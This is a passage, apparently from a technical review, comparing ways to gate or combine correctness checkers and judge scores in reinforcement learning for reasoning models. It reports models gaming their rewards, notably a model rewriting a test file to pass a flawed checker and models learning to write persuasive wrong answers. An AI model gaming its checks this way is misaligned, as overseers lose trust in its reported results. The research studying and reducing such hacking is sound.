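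A narrow band doesn't guarantee this result in every mixed group. As with a small weight in a sum, a wrong answer can score below every correct one and still beat the group's mean. The worst case has one correct response, one wrong response at the top of its band and the rest at the bottom. If α and β are equal, the persuasive wrong answer stays below the mean only when

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2(G-1)}$$

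The limit is about 0.071 for groups of eight, so 0.05 is safe. But Tao and colleagues widened the bands to 0.1, which exceeds the limit, for data with hard-to-check answers, whether alone or mixed with easier data. For a second model, OctoThinker-8B, they also used groups of 16, which lower the limit to 0.033, so even 0.05 is too wide. The resulting advantages are small, at worst about +0.15 for 0.1 with eight responses and about +0.13 for 0.05 with 16.

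### HERO's results

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. It measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with answers that programs often fail to match. For HardVerify-Math, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer.

| Training signal | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
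|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Judge alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, weight of 0.1 on the checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight of 0.5 on the checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight of 0.9 on the checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

HERO beat the best sum by 3.3 points on the easily checked tests and by 11.8 points (about 30 problems) on HardVerify-Math. On a second hard-to-check set, drawn from textbooks, HERO scored 59.3, compared with 53.1 for the checker alone.

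The sums may be a weak comparison for HERO. The reward model's raw scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues tested cut-offs of up to 7 for them, and in one run the average score passed 40. They don't describe rescaling the scores for the sums. If they added the raw scores, a nine-point difference would cancel out correctness even with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the score. HERO's advantage could then come largely from putting the scores on a small scale, which a designer could also do in a sum.

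The large gain on HardVerify-Math did not carry over to OctoThinker-8B. When trained on the easily checked problems, that model scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the checker alone. But its score on the textbook problems rose from 28.9 to 36.7, and its average on the four easily checked tests rose from 37.6 to 40.1.

HERO's main result also provides little evidence about problems that a model never solves. Tao and colleagues selected the easily checked training problems by generating solutions and keeping problems where an answer passed the checker. During training, the average checker reward reached about 0.63 with the checker alone and at least 0.75 with HERO. At those averages, at most 37% and 25% of answer groups, respectively, could have been all wrong.

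The other training set is closer to the hard case, because it contains 2,000 problems on which the generated answer failed the checker. Some of those answers were probably correct but in an unexpected form, and others were wrong. After training on this set, HERO averaged 56.8 on the easily checked tests, compared with 47.4 for the checker alone and 55.1 for the judge alone. On HardVerify-Math, HERO scored 59.0, the checker alone 58.4 and the judge alone 59.2. In the 2026 conference version, Tao and colleagues explain that gains are smaller on this data because many problems receive only zeros from the checker.

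If training divides by the standard deviation, the formula predicts HERO's similarity to the judge alone for groups where every answer is wrong, because the division cancels HERO's rescaling of the scores.

### Grading wrong answers or grading correct ones

To find out which band mattered more, Tao and colleagues turned each one off in turn.

| Responses the judge grades | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
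|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Correct only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Grading only wrong answers added 2.0 and 6.2 points, about twice as much as grading only correct ones. This is the study's best evidence that a hard gate discards something useful. Tao and colleagues argue that wrong answers provide a richer signal because they contain many kinds of errors.

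The order of the two middle rows is less certain than the benefit of combining the two kinds of grading. Wrong-only grading led by 1.1 points on the easily checked tests and by 3.2 points (eight problems) on HardVerify-Math. But the run with no grading scored 1.1 and 1.2 points higher than the main experiment's checker-only run, although the two should be nearly the same. The ablation also doesn't separate wrong answers in mixed groups, where the band has little influence, from those in all-wrong groups.

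### When a narrow band becomes a large advantage

Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, with one at the top of the band, earning a reward of 0.05, and seven at the bottom, each earning −0.05. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, the width of the band cancels, and the top response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

Without the division, the top response gets 0.0875. A lone correct response with a reward of 1 would get 0.875, ten times as much. The division therefore determines whether persuasive wrong answers receive a small or full-size reward.

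HERO also multiplies every reward for a problem by a weight that depends on how much the judge's scores vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+\exp(-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma))}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores for the problem, σ̄ is its running average, and k sets how sharply the weight changes. The appendix limits the weight to between 0.4 and 3.0, but the main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2.0. The weight is meant to emphasize difficult problems, but it multiplies the whole group equally, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

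There are three possible implementations, and the table shows what each would give the top response in the all-wrong group.

| Implementation | Advantage of the top wrong answer | Does the weight matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the rewards, then divide by the standard deviation | +2.65 | no |
| Divide first, then weight the advantages | +1.06 to +7.94 | yes |
| Weight the rewards and don't divide | +0.04 to +0.26 | yes |

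Tao and colleagues say they used GRPO in verl, an open-source training library, but don't say whether they divided by the standard deviation. verl's documentation page, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, lists a setting that turns the division off for Dr.GRPO, which implies that ordinary GRPO divides. The first row is the most literal reading of the paper, because HERO's formula puts the weight on the rewards.

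The reported results fit that reading poorly. Adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easily checked tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math. If the weight cancelled, those gains would be variation between runs, yet they are larger than the differences between grading only wrong answers and grading only correct ones. The paper's name for the step, "advantage reweighting", also suggests the second row.

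Tao and colleagues' advice on band width suggests the third row. They recommend wider bands for data with many all-correct and all-wrong groups, to create more variation within those groups. This works only without the division, which cancels the effect of band width in those groups. In their tests, ±0.05 was best for the easily checked data. On mixed data, ±0.1 gave 58.8 and 71.4, compared with 56.4 and 68.8 for ±0.05.

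The published description therefore doesn't settle whether HERO gives persuasive wrong answers a small or large reward. A designer who wants the band to stay narrow in all-wrong groups should turn the division off, or apply a small weight to those groups after the division.

### Whether the judge can rank wrong answers

Tao and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the groups from one training step, the mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median 0.92, while 13.7% of groups had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing.

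AUROC requires both correct and wrong responses, so the measurement covers only mixed groups. It also doesn't measure how well the judge orders wrong answers. A judge that gave every correct answer 5 and every wrong answer a random score below 5 would have a perfect AUROC, but its ranking of an all-wrong group would be random. A better test would check how the judge ranks wrong answers of known quality, such as solutions that people have graded by how far they get before the first serious error.

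Some evidence suggests that judges do worse where all-wrong groups are common. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied a reward model's step scores to get one score per solution. These scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, much less well on OlympiadBench, and worse still on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low.

Training on the judge alone was also less stable on hard-to-check problems. In one of Tao and colleagues' runs, the average judge score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. The same kind of training on easily checked problems reached about 80% and remained stable. These runs had no checker, whereas HERO's checker still corrects the model in mixed groups. That protection would mostly disappear if nearly every group had only wrong answers and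 the advantages were full-size.

Replacing the seven-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger did not help HERO much. Its score rose from 62.0 to 62.8 on the easily checked tests and fell from 73.2 to 71.4 on HardVerify-Math.

### Step scores only when every response fails

VeriGate uses the judge, a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps, only when every response in a group is wrong. When a group contains both correct and wrong responses, it trains on the ordinary GRPO advantage for correctness. When every response is correct, it uses neither signal, because Agrawal and colleagues consider the problem already solved.

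This is roughly the opposite of a hard gate. The aim is to reinforce the good steps in a failed solution without reinforcing the whole solution. For step j of response i, the method adds up the scores from that step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

S_i is the number of steps in the response and r_{i,k} is the score of step k. The method then standardizes these totals over all the steps in the group, and every token in a step gets that step's advantage. A step therefore gets more credit if high-scoring steps follow it.

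Adding up the scores from each step onward can favour long solutions. For example, a group might consist of two wrong solutions, one with three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the other with six steps scored 0.4 each. The totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first solution, and fall from 2.4 to 0.4 for the second. The good second step of the short solution then gets an advantage of −0.48, while the mediocre second step of the long one gets +1.05.

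Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total in the group, or multiplying every total by the same positive factor, doesn't change the advantages. They present this as protection against reward hacking. But a writing style that adds a constant to every step's score doesn't raise all the totals equally. It raises them most for steps with many others after them, so long solutions still benefit.

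### How VeriGate compares with other ways of using step scores

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table averages the six scores reported for each run.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker alone, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Checker alone, Dr.GRPO | 26.6 |
| One judge score per response, no checker | 10.0 |
| One judge score per response, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
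| Step scores, no checker | 21.7 |
| Step scores, only in all-wrong groups (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the judge to all-wrong groups raised average accuracy by 16.7 points for the single score and by 6.1 points for the step scores. The single-score run also helps test the worry about HERO, because GRPO turns any score differences among the wrong answers into full-size advantages. The run did not collapse and beat checker-only GRPO by 1.9 points.

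The gains over the checker alone are less impressive. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average, and more than two-thirds of that came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr.GRPO, which doesn't use a judge, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average rose from 42.0 to 43.6. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores.

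The runs without a gate also had no checker, so they don't test whether using both signals all the time would help. A separate experiment tested this by adding the correctness reward, weighted at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, to every step score on every problem. Increasing the weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly on AMC and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. This supports keeping the signals separate, but only compared with adding them this way. When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness reward is zero, so the mixture differs from VeriGate only in groups with at least one correct answer.

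Agrawal and colleagues studied the hardest problems by training on 2,969 MATH problems that the small model still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on four of the benchmarks.

| Training signal | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 7.2 | 49.4 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| One judge score per response | 18.1 | 64.5 | 36.4 | 15.7 |
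| VeriGate | 22.9 | 68.0 | 35.0 | 14.4 |

VeriGate did far better than the checker alone, but it may not have taught the model to solve the hard problems. The checker's reward on them stayed close to zero under all three methods, and in one comparison it averaged 0.016 for VeriGate. At that success rate, about 88% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. VeriGate's scores on these four benchmarks were also lower than when it trained on the full MATH set. Some of its lead may come from damage to the checker-only model. That model scored 49.4% on GSM8K here, compared with 61.5% after the same kind of training on hard GSM8K problems.

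VeriGate produced fewer persuasive wrong answers than training on a single judge score. The two models' answers were correct about equally often, but the reward model used in training gave the single-score model an average of 0.51 and VeriGate's model 0.20. A different reward model reversed the order, giving the single-score model 0.03 and VeriGate's 0.14. The single-score model had apparently learned to write answers that the training reward model scored highly. Its high-scoring wrong answers tended to be longer, with more steps and recurring stylistic words.

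### Using the rubric to guide another attempt

A rubric can also help the model produce a better attempt. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RGR-GRPO, a method that shows the model which criteria its best attempt failed and prompts it to try again.

OpenAI's o3 writes a reference solution for each problem, and the researchers discard any with a wrong final answer. o3 then writes a weighted rubric with factual and process criteria. The factual criteria cover intermediate and final results, and the process criteria cover the reasoning. During training, the model samples seven responses, and Qwen3-32B judges whether each meets each criterion. If the best response meets every criterion, the model samples an eighth in the usual way. Otherwise, the model receives the problem, its best response and the failed criteria, and writes a revised solution as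 the eighth response.

A revision can provide a correct response that ordinary sampling would probably miss. If each ordinary attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer. Replacing one of the eight attempts with a revision that succeeds 30% of the time would raise that share to 51%.

The update then trains the model to produce the revised solution from the problem alone. Without the hints, the model might assign low probability to many of the solution's tokens, so the method gives extra weight to improbable tokens. The hints may also reveal too much. If a factual criterion states the correct result, the model can copy it without learning how to derive it.

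A response that meets all the factual criteria earns a reward of 1, and any other response earns the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a wrong answer can earn credit for its reasoning. But Bi and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward between wrong answers remain small.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 problems from several subjects and reported each method's best checkpoint, averaged over 12 benchmarks.

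| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 52.3 |
| Rubric reward, no revisions | 53.7 |
| Rubric reward, a revision in every group | 53.8 |
| Rubric reward, revisions only when no response is perfect | 55.8 |

The rubric reward added 1.4 points over rewarding only the final answer, and selective revisions added another 2.1. Revising in every group gave almost no benefit. The process criteria contributed little, since the full method still averaged 55.2 with only the factual criteria. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selectively telling the model which results it got wrong.

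Giving the model complete solutions was less effective. LUFFY, which mixes solutions written by o3 into the group, averaged 50.5, less than training on the final answer alone. Bi and colleagues attribute LUFFY's instability to o3's solutions being very different from what the model would write itself. A revision of the model's own attempt is closer to its usual output.

Accuracy over many attempts gives some indication of whether a model can solve problems it previously couldn't. On a set of university mathematics problems, the untrained model overtook the model trained on final answers when each had 64 attempts, but the model trained with RGR-GRPO stayed ahead. This suggests that guided revisions did more than make already likely solutions more frequent, although the researchers don't report separate results for problems where every initial attempt was wrong.

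## When the checker is wrong or a correct answer is badly reasoned

Under a hard gate, a checker's mistake affects both the credit for correctness and the credit from the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such mistakes, defines the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, as the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, and the false-positive rate, ρ⁺, as the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. The false-positive rate depends on what "correct" means. If a correct response must also have valid reasoning, a right answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive, even though the checker compared the answers accurately.

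### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Tao and colleagues tested several checkers while designing HERO's banded reward. They used 750 responses, one from each of three models to each of the 250 HardVerify-Math problems. The table covers three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and HERO's reward model, used as a checker that accepts any response that scores above a set threshold. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, and precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the reported rates, which imply that about 386 responses were correct.

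| Checker | Recall | Precision | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's basic rule | 10.1% | 97.5% | 347 | 1 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 237 | 6 |
| verl's math_verify module | 68.4% | 100% | 122 | 0 |
| Trained verifier model | 49.5% | 89.3% | 195 | 23 |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 32 | 169 |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 145 | 66 |

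The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones. A gate that used the best checker would deny all credit to about a third of correct responses, and one that used the worst would deny it to nine in ten. One cause is that a rule may not recognize the same items in a different order, as when a response gives a list and the reference answer is a set.

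These error rates are higher than usual because half of the problems came from a selection of questions prone to false negatives. On widely used mathematics datasets, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct responses (86% recall). *TinyV* (2025) measured the share of rejected responses that were actually correct, which was 38.5% for one rule-based checker. In Tao and colleagues' test, that share was about 25% for the math_verify module and 40% for the Math-Verify library. *TinyV* identified ordinary language in the response or the reference answer as the main cause of false negatives.

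To see how a false negative affects training, suppose the checker wrongly rejects response A in the four-response example. A has the same judge score as C, the persuasive wrong answer.

| Method | A's advantage, checker right | A's advantage, checker wrong | C's advantage, checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hard gate, floor form (λ = 1) | +1.27 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
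| PAPO | +2.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| HERO | +1.09 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Equal-weight sum | +1.27 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

A's advantage falls most under PAPO, because A had the most judge credit to lose. Only the sum keeps A's advantage positive, but it also keeps C's positive. Once the checker has rejected both, A and C have identical scores, so no formula that uses only these scores can raise A's advantage without raising C's. B, the poorly reasoned correct answer, is now the only response that passes, so its advantage rises to +1.73 under the hard gate and PAPO.

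False negatives can do the most damage on problems that the model has already mastered. If the checker independently rejects 14% of correct responses, 70% of groups with eight correct responses contain at least one rejection. When exactly one response is rejected, correctness alone gives it an advantage of −2.65. A recipe that discards uniform groups, such as DAPO, keeps this group because it looks mixed.

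In practice, the checker's errors are correlated. If it rejects only certain forms of an answer, training teaches the model to avoid those forms, which may do little harm. If the reference answer has an unusual form, the checker may reject every correct response in the group. A hard gate then gives no training signal, whereas HERO still ranks the responses by their judge scores. HERO's gain from grading answers marked wrong could therefore come partly from correct answers that the checker rejected. But such cases were probably uncommon in HERO's main training set, which contained easily checked problems.

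### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

A more lenient checker rejects fewer correct answers but lets more wrong ones through the gate. For a judge score of s, the average rewards under the floor form are

$$\text{correct: } (1-\rho^-)(1+\lambda s) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+(1+\lambda s)$$

Under the product, s replaces 1 + λs. These formulas assume that the checker's errors don't depend on the judge's score.

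Suppose the checker is the reward model with a threshold of 1, which rejects 8.3% of correct answers (ρ⁻) and accepts 46.4% of wrong ones (ρ⁺). Under the product formula, correct response B, with a judge score of 0.4, earns 0.37 on average, while the persuasive wrong answer C, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.42. The floor form with λ = 1 ranks B above C, at 1.28 to 0.88. With the math_verify module as the checker, C earns nothing under either formula, because that module accepted no wrong answers in the test.

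Assuming independence is optimistic when the checker and the judge are both models, since a fluent wrong answer may pass both. The error rates were also measured on responses from models that had not been trained against these checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that fine-tuning a model-based checker made it more accurate but also easier to exploit during reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate on a fixed test set may therefore understate how often a trained model will fool the checker.

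### How often a right answer rests on unsound reasoning

Mang and colleagues had four annotators grade correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained on correctness and one on a rubric score. Of 403 correct answers from the correctness-trained model, 152 (38%) had unsound reasoning. With both models combined, the share varied greatly by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correct answers graded | Share with unsound reasoning |
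|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

In one geometry problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. The problem gives the point's position after six rounds and asks for its starting position. The correctness-trained model treated each of the three operations as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to where it started, as do six, so the answer was still right, and a checker that compares only the coordinates can't detect the mistake.

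More capable models made such errors too. Mang and colleagues gave leading models available in September 2025 a set of 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the questions were chosen. The annotators noted that o4-mini leaves out many steps, which may have made its solutions look worse than they were.

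All of these answers pass a hard gate. The floor form then gives an unsound solution full credit for correctness, while the product gives it only the judge's score.

### Training on a rubric score instead of the checker

Mang and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with a judge's score instead of using a gate. They call the judge a rubric reward model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The criteria target flaws the annotators had found, for example by requiring the solution to check when an operation is valid. They must also accept any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to predict those scores. Its reward started at 1 and fell by 0.1 for each point of error.

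On a test of detecting unsound solutions, the rubric model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model that had only a list of common flaws and 0.381 for a general-purpose step reward model. The share of unsound solutions fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at a score of 10, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, one on correctness and one on the rubric score, and had Gemini check the reasoning behind their correct answers to the 2024 AIME problems. The estimated chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% with the correctness reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Solutions with Miracle Steps, where the correct answer appears after a failed derivation, fell from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions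 fell from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute that rise to longer solutions, which give the model more chances for minor slips.

Human grading shows a smaller change. With four responses per question from each model, sound correct answers rose from 251 to 304, while unsound ones went from 152 to 153. The unsound share of correct answers therefore fell only from 38% to 33%.

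Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted flaws. They left out solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because the rubric reward can't correct flaws that the rubric misses. The 71% reduction in Miracle Steps therefore covers only solutions with less than a perfect score.

Gemini's own errors matter less for the comparison. It flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that humans judged sound and missed 9 of the 304 they judged unsound. Over 1,024 attempts, even a few misses could make a problem look soundly solved when it isn't. But eight of the nine misses were in the correctness-trained model's solutions, so they probably don't explain the rubric-trained model's lead.

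The experiment shows that a process score can improve reasoning in ways that a correctness reward doesn't. It doesn't test whether the score works better alone or when it counts only for verified correct answers.

### Paying for the answer only when the steps are right

Another option is to reverse the gate and give credit for the final answer only if the reasoning passes. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compared this rule with weighted sums. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, so a program could check every step.

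The program extracts each quantity that the solution defines, then compares its value and the quantities it depends on with the known solution. The process score, R_pv, is the share of required quantities for which everything matches. Extra steps don't lower the score. The weighted reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

where R_out is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The strict rule pays R_out only when R_pv is 1, so a single wrong or missing step reduces the reward to zero.

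Among the weighted sums, a weight of 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps gave the best balance. With those weights, a solution with nine of ten steps right and a wrong answer earns 0.72, while one with a right answer and only half of its steps right earns 0.60. The strict rule gives both solutions nothing. Scoring the solution with the wrong answer higher would be risky if fluent writing could mislead the judge, but here a program had verified the nine steps.

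Training used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, including the process score raised single-attempt accuracy by 4% to 5%, and the strict rule brought further gains. But the evaluation counted a solution as correct only when every step and the final answer were right, which is what the strict rule rewards, so the result doesn't show that the strict rule produces more correct final answers.

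The strict rule also gives no signal on a problem where the model never produces a fully correct solution. Zhang and colleagues limited this loss of signal by choosing training problems that the model could sometimes solve. In natural mathematics, a valid solution may also use different intermediate quantities from the reference, and a parser like this one would reject it.

### When each score can veto the other

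If the process score is also pass or fail, the reversed gate and the hard gate give the same reward, the product of the two scores. A response earns 1 if both scores pass and 0 otherwise.

Requiring both the checker and the judge to accept a response lets fewer bad responses through but rejects more good ones. Suppose the checker accepts 86% of correct answers and the judge accepts 83% of sound solutions, as Gemini did in Mang and colleagues' human comparison. If their errors are independent, only 71% of sound, correct responses earn the reward. The judge also rejects 97% of the unsound solutions that reach a correct answer.

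With the floor form, the judge can't withhold all credit from an answer the checker accepts. This protects good solutions that the judge scores too low, but it also protects wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. The product is therefore more useful when the checker is easy to fool, and the floor when the judge often underrates good answers.

### VARL's gated discriminator

*Right in the Right Way* tests the product with a checker that the model can cheat. Its method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), uses a trained discriminator instead of a rubric judge. The discriminator estimates the probability that an output came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the model. The reward is

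$$R = z \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

Here z is 1 if the output y passes the checker and 0 otherwise, x is the problem, and D is the discriminator's probability. The function φ selects the part of the output that the discriminator receives. In bug fixing, for example, it removes the reasoning and keeps the final program.

The discriminator trains alongside the model, but only on outputs that passed the checker, because its score has no effect on the others. Half of those outputs are recent and half come from throughout training, so the discriminator still works on the kinds of outputs the model produced earlier. It stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the model to learn from.

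For a given problem, the expected reward is the product of two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha A$$

where α is the share of outputs that pass the checker and A is the average discriminator score among those outputs. The paper's formal statement averages the score over all outputs, which is accurate only when passing and failing outputs have the same average score. If half of the outputs pass, with an average score of 0.8, and the rest average 0.2, the true expected reward is 0.4, but the paper's formula gives 0.25.

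During training, the vetoes work by multiplication. Doubling either the pass rate or the discriminator score, A, doubles the expected reward. If A is close to zero, the expected reward is too, even with a pass rate of 100%.

The researchers considered other ways to turn the discriminator's probability into a reward, including the log-odds, which are negative for any probability below one half. A correct response with a probability of 0.2 would get −1.39, less than the 0 for a wrong response, so training could discourage correct responses. The probability itself avoids this because it is always positive. It also can't exceed 1, which limits how much a single response can influence training.

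### Bug fixing and a checker that the model can rewrite

For bug fixing, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human-written repairs. A repair counted as correct if the program passed all its tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone. Its changes were close in size to the human ones, while the model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction not to. Imitating the human repairs, or training on the discriminator's score alone, produced small changes but little improvement in accuracy.

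One program sorted a list in a way that left the variable empty and used Python's ^ operator, which does not compute powers. The imitation-trained model corrected only the operator, while VARL's model corrected both errors and left the rest of the program almost unchanged.

The other test, Countdown-Code, has a deliberately flawed checker. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return a solution file and an unchanged test file. The checker runs the solution against the returned test file, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Given the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, VARL's model tried several combinations and found 54/2 + 29. The model trained only on the checker's reward stopped working on the arithmetic and changed the test.

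The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate solutions from o4-mini, 10% of which cheated. They measured hacking as the pass rate on the returned tests minus the pass rate on the original tests. When training continued with the checker's reward alone, hacking stayed above 96%, even with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. VARL reduced it to 1%. Accuracy on the original tests rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained with those tests as its checker.

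Hacking briefly increased around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell to a final rate of 1%. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the model. A calculation supports this. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and all of the model's passing outputs do, an ideal discriminator that judges only by whether an output cheats would score a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. This doesn't fully explain the drop to 1%, because a model that matched the demonstrations exactly would still cheat 10% of the time.

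The same example shows why adding and multiplying gave very different results on Countdown-Code. A cheating output with a discriminator score of 0.09 gets a reward of 0.09 under the product but 1.09 under the sum. The floor form with λ = 1 also gives 1.09, because the output passes the checker and so satisfies the gate. *Right in the Right Way* didn't test a floor, but the formula shows that a floor has no advantage over the sum for cheating responses that pass the checker.

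In bug fixing, adding the two rewards and multiplying them produced similar results. Small changes look more human than large ones, so the discriminator's reward can gradually push the model toward them, and a small change doesn't stop a program from passing its tests. Training therefore put less pressure on the model to sacrifice one reward for the other.

These results don't show that a rubric judge would stop the cheating. The discriminator's input included the altered test file, and its training continued as the model changed. A fixed judge given only the reasoning would miss the alteration, and one given the files would need a rubric that covers it. VARL also needs demonstrations that mostly show the intended behaviour, and the researchers caution that it won't always prevent reward hacking.

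### V-Rubrics' veto for specific mistakes

A designer can limit the judge's veto to particular mistakes. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a model to answer questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote roughly seven criteria per question, covering what the image shows, whether the conclusions follow, and whether the response obeys the instructions. Some criteria are pitfalls, which describe a likely mistake or invented detail.

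The reward gives equal weight to the answer and the rubric:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rub}}$$

R_ans is 1 if a judge finds the final answer equivalent to the reference, and R_rub is the weighted share of the positive criteria that the response meets. If the judge confirms that the response commits a pitfall, the response gets credit for neither R_ans nor R_rub. A failed call to the judge doesn't count as a pitfall.

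A wrong answer can still earn credit under this scheme. If it meets every positive criterion and avoids the pitfalls, it earns 0.5, the same as a correct answer that meets none of the positive criteria. A correct answer that falls into a pitfall earns nothing.

The veto can also help a persuasive wrong answer in the same group. If response A in the four-response example commits a pitfall, its reward falls from 0.95 to 0, while B, C and D still earn 0.70, 0.45 and 0.10. C, the persuasive wrong answer, is now above the group's average, and its advantage rises from −0.32 to +0.49. This happens even if the judge was right about A. A hard gate on correctness would prevent this by keeping C's reward at zero.

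Tian and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images. The table gives the average over four measures of general and academic image understanding.

| Training signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.93 |
| Answer alone | 66.25 |
| Answer and rubric, one combined reward | 67.74 |
| Answer and rubric, separate advantages | 68.04 |

The last version calculates separate advantages for the answer and each criterion. It applies a criterion's advantage only up to the sentence on which the judge based its decision, when the program can locate that sentence. The gain over the combined reward is only 0.30 points, and the two changes were introduced together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

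On seven measures of visual mathematics, charts and logic, the main rubric run averaged 62.45, compared with 61.94 for the answer-only run. The gain may not come entirely from the reward, because the rubric run used 192 questions per training batch and the answer-only run used 480. No run removed the veto while keeping the other criteria, so the results don't show whether the veto helped.

The veto makes errors in the rubric more harmful. The judge that applies the criteria receives the response and the text of each criterion, but not the image. If Gemini misread a chart and listed the correct value as a pitfall, the judge could not detect the error, and every response that reported the value correctly could lose all of its answer and rubric credit.

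## What a gated model still learns about pleasing the judge

A hard gate gives a persuasive wrong answer no reward, but it doesn't stop the model from writing one. In the four-response example, C and D get the same negative advantage, so training discourages C for being wrong and adds no penalty for its persuasiveness. The judge's scores affect only the rewards for correct answers. A style that it scores highly in those answers could still appear in wrong ones.

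### Why a rewarded manner could spread to wrong answers

The checker runs only after the model has finished writing, and the model often can't tell whether its answer is right. Suppose that ending a solution with a confident check raises the judge's score from 0.5 to 0.9, whether or not the check is sound. Under the floor form with λ = 1, a correct response earns 1.9 with this ending and 1.5 without it, while a wrong response earns nothing either way. If 60% of responses are correct, the ending adds 0.24 to the average reward. Under an equal-weight sum it would add 0.40. In general, if a manner raises the judge's score by Δs and doesn't affect accuracy p, it adds

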